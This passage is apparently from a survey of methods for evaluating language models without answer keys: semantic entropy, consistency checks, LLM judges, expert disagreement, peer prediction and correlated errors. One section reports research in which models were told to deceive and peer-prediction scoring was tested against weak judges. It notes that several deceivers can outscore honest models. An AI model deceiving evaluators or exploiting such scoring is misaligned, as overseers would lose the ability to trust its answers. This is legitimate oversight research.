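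Say the ten answers fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The river undermines a pier | 6 | 0.6 |
| Rust weakens the main beams | 3 | 0.3 |
| Traffic overloads the bridge | 1 | 0.1 |

The spread of the answers over these groups is their *semantic entropy*:

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ when all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum, which gives 0.39 for the bridge. Before this division, the bridge's score is 0.90. Since $e^{0.90}\approx 2.5$, the answers are about as spread out as if the model were choosing evenly among 2.5 explanations.

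Without the grouping, the ten sentences would count as ten different answers and the entropy would be 2.30. If the program grouped the sentences but failed to match two of the six pier answers with the other four, the entropy would still rise from 0.90 to 1.28, so it is worth reading some of the groups by hand.

Farquhar and others made the method widely known in a 2024 *Nature* article on detecting hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence. The method needs many answers per question, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposed a substitute that takes less computation. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting answers, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects that small disturbances to a model can change those probabilities a lot. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification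 and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) uses the measure to decide how much weight to give a model's opinions about cause and effect.

### Rewording the question

The idea of testing models that may outperform people by looking for contradictions comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023). They start from pairs of relations. If some inputs stand in a relation $P$ that a person can verify, then the true answers must stand in a relation $Q$, even if nobody knows what they are. A model $f$ is consistent if its own answers stand in relation $Q$ whenever the inputs stand in relation $P$:

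$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \Rightarrow\ Q\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

One counterexample proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which. (Software testers had long used the same trick, under the name of metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output they didn't know.)

For rewording, $P$ is "these are the same question" and $Q$ is "these are the same answer". Fluri and his co-authors took 104 forecasting questions and had GPT-4 write three rewordings of each. For example, one version asked whether the Cavendish banana's share of global exports would fall below 50 percent by 2035, and another asked whether its contribution to worldwide exports would drop under 50 percent before 2035. The score for each question is the largest gap between any two of the model's probabilities. It exceeded 0.2 on 12.5 percent of questions for GPT-4 and on 30.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo, both 2023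 models. They also asked the identical question four times and found that randomness could explain less than a fifth of these large gaps.

They also looked for a prompt that would help. When they told GPT-4 to restate each question in a standard form and answer the restated version, large gaps became slightly more common (14.4 percent). When they told it to answer each question together with its opposite, large errors on negations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but large gaps between rewordings rose to 17.3 percent.

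A changed answer isn't always a mistake, because the rewording may have changed the question. If repairs closed one lane of a bridge, the answer to "Will repairs disrupt traffic on the bridge by 2036?" would be yes, but the answer to "Will the bridge close for repairs by 2036?" would be no. A model should therefore give the first question a higher probability, but the test would lower its score for doing so. Fluri and his co-authors removed bad rewordings by hand and warn that they may have missed some. Scorers should preferably check each pair before seeing the model's answers, by trying to describe an event that would give the two versions different answers. If they can, they should drop the pair.

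### Changing a detail that should not matter

Chess engines have played better than any human for decades, so a person can't tell whether an engine has judged a difficult position correctly. But a novice can see that if White and Black swap positions, and the turn swaps too, the player to move has the same chances as before. Fluri and colleagues ran four checks of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). They used 400,000 positions for each check except the one on rotated boards, which used 200,000.

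| What changed | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns rotated or mirrored | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Engine's own recommended move played | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, but rotating or mirroring a position changed a player's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move, but its estimate fell to zero after Black played that move.

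Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven. A program that searched for failures by breeding new positions from the most inconsistent ones found up to nine times more than random sampling did. Someone who tests a strong model with a few hundred random questions may therefore find no failures even when bad ones exist.

A model trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights behaved the same way. When the researchers reworded a random fact in a case, the model changed its verdict only if it had been close to undecided. But when they reworded the fact the model gave most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped.

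A second legal test changed details that should push the decision in only one direction. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then decided again with their criminal records made better or worse. In 78 cases it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. By the convention used here, this is a failure of formal conformity, because detecting it requires an outside rule (a worse record can't help). Most of the forecasting checks in the same work also test formal conformity. They include the probability axioms and the requirement that a record for the 100 metres can't get slower over time. GPT-4 clearly broke rules like the one about the 100 metres on 16 percent of questions.

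### Rating answers and then comparing them

LLM judges usually either score each answer or pick the better of two. Running both methods on the same answers shows whether the results agree.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' scores agreed with their pairwise comparisons on about 10,800 pairs of answers. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 5. A pair counts as a conflict if the higher-scoring answer doesn't win the comparison, or if two answers with equal scores don't tie. *TrustJudge* also looked for preferences that don't form a ranking. A set of four answers fails if it contains three where A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C, or where A ties with B and B with C but A and C don't tie.

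Their remedy has the judge score on a 100-point scale and takes the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Suppose, on a 5-point scale, the judge gives two answers each a 60 percent chance of deserving a 4, but puts the other 40 percent on a 5 for the first and a 3 for the second. Both would get a 4 if only the most likely score counted, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. For comparisons, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the method adds its probabilities for win, loss and tie across the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total.

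| Judge | Conflicts between scores and comparisons | Sets of four without a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% |

The conflict rates before the remedy overstate the problem. Two answers can both deserve a 4 while one is slightly better, and this definition counts that as a conflict. Most of the failures in the comparisons came from ties, which are common under the standard method because it records one whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. GPT-4o's remaining conflict rate of 22.6 percent is harder to excuse, since the finer scale produces few equal scores.

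The remedy also did much more for consistency than for accuracy. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, nearly three quarters of the sets without a ranking disappeared, but the share of comparisons that matched the human-checked answer rose only from 80.4 to 81.6 percent. The smallest judge gained more, going from 72.1 to 78.9 percent. An evaluator who adopts this method gets a usable ranking, which is worth having, but shouldn't take the missing contradictions as a sign that the judge has become much better. (It also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.)

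### Checking the reasons against the verdict

The most expensive test uses a second model to check whether each explanation supports the verdict. Zhang and colleagues applied it to LLM judges that decide whether an answer to a medical or scientific question meets a given criterion and explain why. The second model was GPT-OSS-120B. To pass, an explanation for "met" has to cover every part of the criterion, while one for "not met" only has to identify one missing part. Vague explanations fail. The score is the share of verdicts whose explanations pass. The second model can also make mistakes, so people should check some of its decisions.

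When a model's answer and reason disagree, a reader can't rely on the reason to understand or contest the answer. The disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. In the first bridge answer, "0.31. Closure is more likely than not", the number was right and the reason was wrong.

In seven of eight settings, explanations agreed with verdicts more often when the judge gave its verdict first. A judge that has already given its verdict can't have used the explanation to reach it, so agreement may be higher simply because the judge wrote the explanation to fit the verdict. Such an explanation can still misstate what caused the verdict. Verdict-first judging was also the most accurate method in five of the eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Zhang and his co-authors suggest that when the explanation comes first, a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and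 then follow it to a mistaken verdict.

They also asked the judge for every verdict under a strict, a neutral and a permissive rule. The strict rule accepts only what the answer states directly, and the permissive one also accepts what it reasonably implies. Their robustness score is the share of cases in which the verdict stays the same under all three. But if an answer only implies that a patient should see a doctor, "not met" is correct under the strict rule and "met" is correct under the permissive one. A perfect judge would change its verdict and so score lower than a judge that ignored the instructions, which would score 1. The score is still useful for finding borderline cases for a person to read.

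Yes-or-no verdicts agreed better with their explanations than ratings from 0 to 10 did, but the ratings were more stable in seven of eight settings. Some of that stability comes from how it is scored, because a mismatched pair gets 0.9 when a judge wavers between 6 and 7 but 0 when it wavers between yes and no. Checking all the criteria in a single call saves money, but it made verdicts less repeatable in seven of eight settings, and the smaller of the two judges became more lenient.

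In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ask a model to write something with a given property, such as an answer with a deliberately flawed reason, and then ask the same model in a new call whether the text has that property. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer to the underlying question. Since guessing would pass some of these tests half the time, they rescale the pass rate $C$ to $(C-p)/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate expected from guessing. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch, listed its attributes, and then denied that the line had all of them. A model that approves whatever it sees would do well on many of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from this tendency.

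### The same wrong answer every time

All these tests can miss an error that a model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is false and fifteen random samples all mean the same as that answer. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions for models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a greater share of the errors that larger models make.

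Semantic entropy can't detect self-consistent errors, because it measures how much a model's answers vary, and these don't. Tan and his co-authors scored detectors by how often they rank a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result, 0.58, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy does poorly there because models pick up the misconceptions from people and repeat them confidently.

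*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often models give consistent but wrong answers to hard questions. It used 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by participants in a graduate course, with fifty answers per question in each run. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall. Agreement correlated with correctness in every comparison, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models answer many more such questions correctly, so the 48 percent figure shouldn't be applied to them.

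The answers agreed partly because the model was repeating a position in the list, regardless of content. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that when Ding shuffled the four options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29. Shuffling the options between repeats takes no extra effort and removes this kind of false agreement.

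Reasoning before answering makes errors more alike. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that nothing else about the model changed, and computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n_a$ of $n$ wrong answers are the particular answer $a$, this is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Four wrong answers of 12, 12, 12 and 15 score 0.5, because three of the six pairs match. On a set of mathematics problems, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average agreement among wrong answers from 0.38 to 0.51, and agreement rose in all ten comparisons of model and benchmark. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right, from 37 to 14 percent averaged over the ten comparisons. So a reasoning model deserves more trust overall, but when it is wrong, asking again is less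 likely to reveal the error.

In tests by Tan and his co-authors, the probability a model assigns to its own words detected self-consistent errors poorly, with scores between 0.46 and 0.63, even though that probability could be low when every sample agrees. Althoubi found that in the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off but of error with reasoning on.

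The most worrying result comes from medicine, where Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models' scores on their write-then-judge tests with how often each model repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for differences in medical knowledge. But ten models is a small sample, and within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict mistakes on that topic. The link also weakened considerably without the test in which a model writes and then endorses a correct answer with an incomplete reason. Many of the confirmed mistakes were omissions, such as a missing safety warning, so that test may just measure tolerance for omissions. The finding is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency, but it doesn't show that consistency causes errors.

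Comparing answers with a different model's may reveal errors that asking the same model repeatedly can't. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap isn't always so small, though. Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

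## Using other judges as a stand-in for truth

A town that can't check a model's answer about its bridge can put the same question to three engineers, or to three other models, and see whether they agree. If each judge is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on about 90 percent. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right on 80 percent, the same as a single judge.

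Agreement among judges is a fourth kind of information. It compares an answer with other judges' answers, whereas the three criteria compare it with the evidence, a rule or the model's own other answers. Judges can agree without having looked at the evidence. For example, three engineers who remember the same outdated inspection report will outvote a fourth who has read the new one.

Evaluators still use agreement with other judges because, for some questions, they have little else to score against. No file or rule settles whether a comment is toxic or a research idea is promising, and an experienced judge may know things that nobody has written down.

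### Raters who would accept more than one answer

When there is no answer key, researchers usually have several people rate each item and treat the most common rating as correct. This works badly when a rater finds more than one rating reasonable, a situation Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater must pick one option, from a "response set", where the rater ticks every option that could reasonably apply.

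Suppose a hundred people rate two comments, and raters who would accept both labels choose at random when they have to pick one:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 say "toxic" |
| Comment B | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 say "toxic" |

A moderator who removes every comment that at least 60 percent of people would accept as toxic should remove A, which 70 percent would accept as toxic, and keep B. The forced choices are the same for both comments, so the moderator can't use them to make this decision. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the instructions never leave raters to choose between two answers they consider reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option for such items.

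The problem affects which LLM judge an evaluator picks, because models break these ties differently from one another and presumably from people. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices and Mistral Small came seventh. Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against response sets, and Claude's decisions to keep or remove a comment were 30 percent less consistent with people's. However, the researchers built the human response sets from existing forced choices, under a range of assumptions about how people break ties, rather than collecting them directly. The result therefore shows how badly forced choice can mislead, but the effect in a real evaluation could be smaller.

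The remedy takes little extra work. The evaluator can ask people for response sets and then, for each option, compare the share of people who accept it with the share of the judge's repeated answers that accept it. If forced ratings already exist, the evaluator can collect both kinds of rating for about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in these experiments.

### Matching the taste of experts

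Experts disagree for other reasons too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 model-written research proposals from 1 to 5. When two researchers each preferred one proposal to another, they preferred the same one 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The revised preferences they held with strong confidence agreed with researchers outside the discussion 68 percent of the time.

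Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. A conversation is less likely to settle the 23 percent of cases where they predicted different results, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21 percent where they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a single confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, and that preference serves as the correct answer. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with it 77 percent of the time. The more usual calculation gives 83 percent, but it requires another researcher who scored both proposals, so it covers only 50 of the pairs. The models they tested scored between 41 and 60 percent.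 The best, Claude Fable 5, did only narrowly better than guessing, and luck could explain the other models' differences from chance.

Part of the gap arose because the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question it responded to, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent accuracy.

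A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used little computation and couldn't search the web. More time might change both groups' verdicts. The filtering also keeps pairs on which experts are more likely to agree, so the human figure is hard to generalise. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which lead to good research, so a model that scored 100 percent would have learned to predict these researchers' opinions, which may be wrong.

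### What a disagreement proves

Disagreement is more informative than agreement in one respect, because it proves that at least one judge is wrong. Suppose two judges answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and differ on three. Exactly one judge is right on each of those three, which gives three correct answers, and the other seven questions can add at most 14. The judges therefore have at most 17 correct answers between them, an average of 8.5 each, so at least one judge got no more than eight of the ten right.

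The same arithmetic applies to human experts. In MT-Bench, a dataset in which judges compare pairs of chatbot answers, the experts agree about 80 percent of the time. Two experts who disagree on a fifth of the items can't average more than 90 percent accuracy, whatever the right answers are. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) recommends that anyone who builds an answer key from expert opinion publish this kind of accuracy limit along with the agreement rate.

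His own method needs even less information. It uses only how often each judge gave each label, and asks which levels of accuracy those totals allow. Let $R_r$ be the number of times a judge gave label $r$, $Q_t$ the unknown number of items whose correct label is $t$, and $N_{rt}$ the unknown number of items with correct label $t$ that the judge labelled $r$. For $Q$ items, these numbers must satisfy

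$$\sum_t N_{rt}=R_r,\qquad \sum_r N_{rt}=Q_t,\qquad \sum_t Q_t=Q,\qquad N_{rt}\ge 0$$

The judge's accuracy on label $t$ is $N_{tt}/Q_t$. Once the evaluator assumes values for the $Q_t$, the totals in the answer key, every condition is linear, and an integer linear program can test whether all the judges could reach a given minimum accuracy on every label. The evaluator repeats this for every possible set of totals. If no set lets all the judges reach the minimum, the test raises an alarm, and the evaluator knows that at least one judge falls short without having seen any correct answers.

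Corrada-Emmanuel tries this on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, which GPT-4 and the dataset's creators had both judged. With three labels, 351 sets of totals are possible. The last row below is one of them.

| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators' verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |

With this key, the creators could be right on 5 of the 6 items in the first column, 10 of the 15 in the second and all 4 ties. GPT-4 could be right on 4 of 6, all 15, and 3 of 4. Both would reach two thirds on every label. No key lets both do better than that, because it could then contain at most 5, 14 and 4 items of the three kinds, which is only 23. A minimum above two thirds therefore sets off the alarm. (Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any minimum above 46 percent would do so, but the key in the table is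 a counterexample.)

The alarm can fail to go off even when a judge is very poor. Outside experts called seven of the 25 pairs ties, and GPT-4 agreed with them on at most one of the seven, yet a minimum of 60 percent would not have exposed it. Two judges who always agree never set off the alarm, even if they are wrong every time, because an answer key that matches all their answers is always possible. When the alarm does go off, it doesn't identify the judge at fault. The questions may also have no correct answers, which is a real possibility when judging toxicity or the promise of a research idea.

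### Peer prediction

Peer prediction instead gives an answer credit for helping to predict what others will answer, so a judge can earn credit while disagreeing with the majority. Economists developed it to get honest reviews and ratings from people when nobody could check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately. The evaluator picks one answer as the *source* and another as the *target*. A further model, the *expert*, first gives the probability of the target's answer knowing only the question, and then gives it again after reading the source's answer. The source scores the change in the logarithm:

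$$S=\log \Pr(\text{target}\mid\text{source})-\log \Pr(\text{target})$$

The evaluator repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then averages the scores each participant received as a source. The source's response only has to help the expert predict the target's response, so the expert doesn't need the right answer.

Take two participants that judge whether a bridge will close within ten years. Each says yes to 40 percent of such questions. When one says yes, the other does so 70 percent of the time, and when one says no, the other says yes 20 percent of the time. If the expert knows these figures, the scores in natural logarithms are:

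| Source's answer | Expert's probability of a yes from the target | Score if the target says yes | Score if the target says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56 | ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 |
| No | 0.2 | ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 | ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 |
| "Hard to say" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the source has concluded that the bridge will close. It should then expect the target to say yes with probability 0.7. Saying yes has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.56 − 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.18. Saying no has an expected score of about −0.40, and an evasive answer scores 0. The honest answer therefore has the highest expected score, even though nobody will know for ten years whether it was right.

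This is an instance of a general theorem. If all the participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same view of how likely each combination of answers is, then honesty by everyone is an equilibrium. No participant can raise its expected score by lying while the rest are honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. This is because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so the source expects the best score when the expert's forecast of the target matches the source's own beliefs. The source's answer in effect determines that forecast, and an honest answer makes it match, provided the expert draws the same conclusion from the answer as the source does.

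Language models trained on different data won't share a prior exactly. An expert that thought two participants usually contradicted each other would lower its probability of a yes after reading a yes, and the source could then gain by lying. In a second theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the priors all come from one population and differ by a limited amount, and if the pools of participants and experts are large enough.

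The pools would have to be very large, though. Suppose the priors in the bridge example differ by at most a factor of two and none links the answers more strongly than the table does. The theorem's condition then requires almost 900 participants, and as many experts, to guarantee with 95 percent probability that no one can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Even a gain of 0.1 would be most of the average honest score of 0.13. The experiments used a handful of models, so any success they had is independent evidence, and the theorem does little to explain it.

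In both theorems, "honest" means only that a participant reports the answer it arrived at, which can be false. The guarantee also depends on the other participants being honest. For example, if the target always reports the opposite of what it has concluded and the expert doesn't know this, a source that has concluded "yes" has an expected score of −0.32 for reporting "yes" and −0.01 for reporting "no".

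### Weak experts and deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, using the correct answers only to check the results. When Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions, the larger ones tended to get higher scores from an expert model with 7 billion parameters.

In the main experiments, some copies of a model were told to deceive and others to answer honestly. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters and the experts between 0.135 and 7 billion. Ordinary LLM judges of the same sizes as the experts did worse than guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction improved as the gap grew and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The proposed explanation is that a capable expert can work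 out the target's answer alone, whereas a weak one must rely on the source. A misleading source therefore harms the weak expert's prediction more and loses more points.

They also used the scores for training. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Further training to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones recovered most of the loss, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using ratings from a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge instead recovered less.

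The case for peer prediction is weaker when the expert is relatively capable. The next table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
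| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer prediction scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are usually low, and they report a correlation of 0.50 when comparing average scores with average accuracy by subject. But 0.50 is itself an average, and the correlation is 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. An evaluator who has a judge about as capable as the participants should therefore prefer the judge, and one who doesn't should first try several small experts on questions from the same subject with known answers.

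The results also depend on how many participants deceive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants mostly still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

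The most serious objection to using other judges is that models learn from much the same text and may therefore make the same mistakes. Peer prediction does not protect against this. If most models share a misconception about bridges, a source that repeats it earns points because it helps the expert predict the target's answer.

Models do share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random errors. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random errors. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also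 between more accurate models, even from different companies.

When an evaluator uses one model's answers as the key for grading another, the second model gets credit for errors the two share. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. If the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the 20, it scores 72 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that each judge they tried overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. Each also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong.

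Adding more models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but there is no way to tell which one from the votes alone. Ding found that four GPT and Claude models all failed on six of 46 hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, each usually repeated it with high consistency.

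A large panel of judges can provide little more information than a small one if the judges' errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation $\rho$, the average rating of $n$ judges is as precise as the average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is about two independent judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a recent measurement by Kohli in which nine frontier models provided roughly two votes' worth of independent information.

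Gorbett and colleagues study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and these errors correlate at $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$\text{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models wrongly accept 10 and 5 percent of false claims, and their errors are independent, they will both accept 0.5 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to about 2.5 percent, five times as many.

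The standard advice is to choose models from different companies or families, but in one study of 15 open-weight models, mixing families had little effect on shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second method of measurement, the share rose slightly. Both methods read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, and the effect on written answers may differ. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so an evaluator will learn more by measuring a particular pair's shared errors than by checking who made the models.

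That measurement normally needs an answer key, but part of it can be done without one. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one. Suppose that both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and that in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The evaluator can prove those 6 shared errors without knowing which statements are false. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true statement, and the evaluator can't distinguish these errors from correct agreement using the answers alone. When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test could prove that at least 11 percent were. The test detects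 the fewest shared errors in models that rarely contradict themselves, because when they accept a false statement, they almost always reject its opposite.

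## Testing whether the scores track accuracy

Suppose one model's bridge forecasts are much more coherent than another's. The town would like to conclude that they are also more accurate. It will have to wait ten years to check this on its own bridge, but it can already test whether more coherent forecasts are more accurate for other bridges.

### Running the test on questions with known answers

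The town needs questions that resemble its own and whose answers the models could not have seen. It might choose 300 bridges, take the file on each as it stood a year ago, and ask the models how likely the bridge was to close in the following year. The models' training data must end before that year begins.

The town should put these questions to the models exactly as it will put the real ones, because how a question is asked can change a coherence score severalfold. It should also compute the label-free scores (those that need no outcomes) before it looks up which bridges closed. Otherwise it could pick whichever score happened to fit.

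Once the town has the Brier scores, it can check whether they are related to incoherence, both across models and within a single model. Across models, each data point is one model's average incoherence and average Brier score. If the two rise together, the town has a reason to choose the more coherent model. Within one model, each data point is a bridge, and a relation would show which of that model's answers deserve a second look. This second comparison requires several related questions about every bridge. To get them, Paleka and colleagues sketch a method in which a language model writes questions related to each original question, and the evaluator averages the results of the checks that include the original.

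Both comparisons need a lot of data. With four models, the comparison across models has only four data points, even if there are three hundred bridges. Within a model, the score on a single bridge depends mostly on luck, since a well-founded forecast of 0.7 gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the bridge closes and 0.49 if it doesn't. It helps to sort the bridges into thirds by incoherence and compare the average Brier score of each third.

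### When the two relations disagree

A relation across models says nothing about the answers of any one of them. Here are three imaginary models, with each model's answers split into a more coherent and a less coherent half:

| Model | More coherent half: incoherence, Brier | Less coherent half: incoherence, Brier | All answers: incoherence, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00, 0.16 | 0.04, 0.14 | 0.02, 0.15 |
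| B | 0.04, 0.20 | 0.08, 0.18 | 0.06, 0.19 |
| C | 0.08, 0.24 | 0.12, 0.22 | 0.10, 0.23 |

The last column shows a perfect correlation, and model A is the right choice. But the more coherent half of A's answers is less accurate than the other half, so it would be a mistake to trust those answers more. This could happen if a model is most coherent where it is overconfident.

Real models differ widely in how well their consistency predicts their accuracy. *CancerGUIDE* (2025), which tests models on cancer treatment guidelines, reports correlations between the two for eight models or settings. On one of its two measures, the correlations range from −0.65 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.93 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. GPT-5's correlation was only 0.48 with high reasoning effort, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. *When are likely answers right?*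 (2026) compares a model's different answers to the same question. The probability the model gave an answer usually had little relation to whether that answer was correct, except on one set of mathematics problems.

Whether more consistent models are also more accurate depends on which models the evaluator includes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy with the share of answers that stayed the same when the question was reworded. The correlation was −0.51 among smaller models and 0.79 among larger ones. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found no clear positive relation on medical questions. Llama 3.2 was only moderately consistent but had the highest accuracy on most datasets, while Gemma 2 was consistent but inaccurate.

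A score that barely varies can't separate accurate models from inaccurate ones either. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models on eye-test charts in which every symbol pointed the same way. In their fast modes, the models gave every symbol on a chart the same direction in 96 to 100 percent of trials, although their accuracy differed sharply. Even Gemini, the least accurate, would have passed a consistency check.

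### Leaked answers

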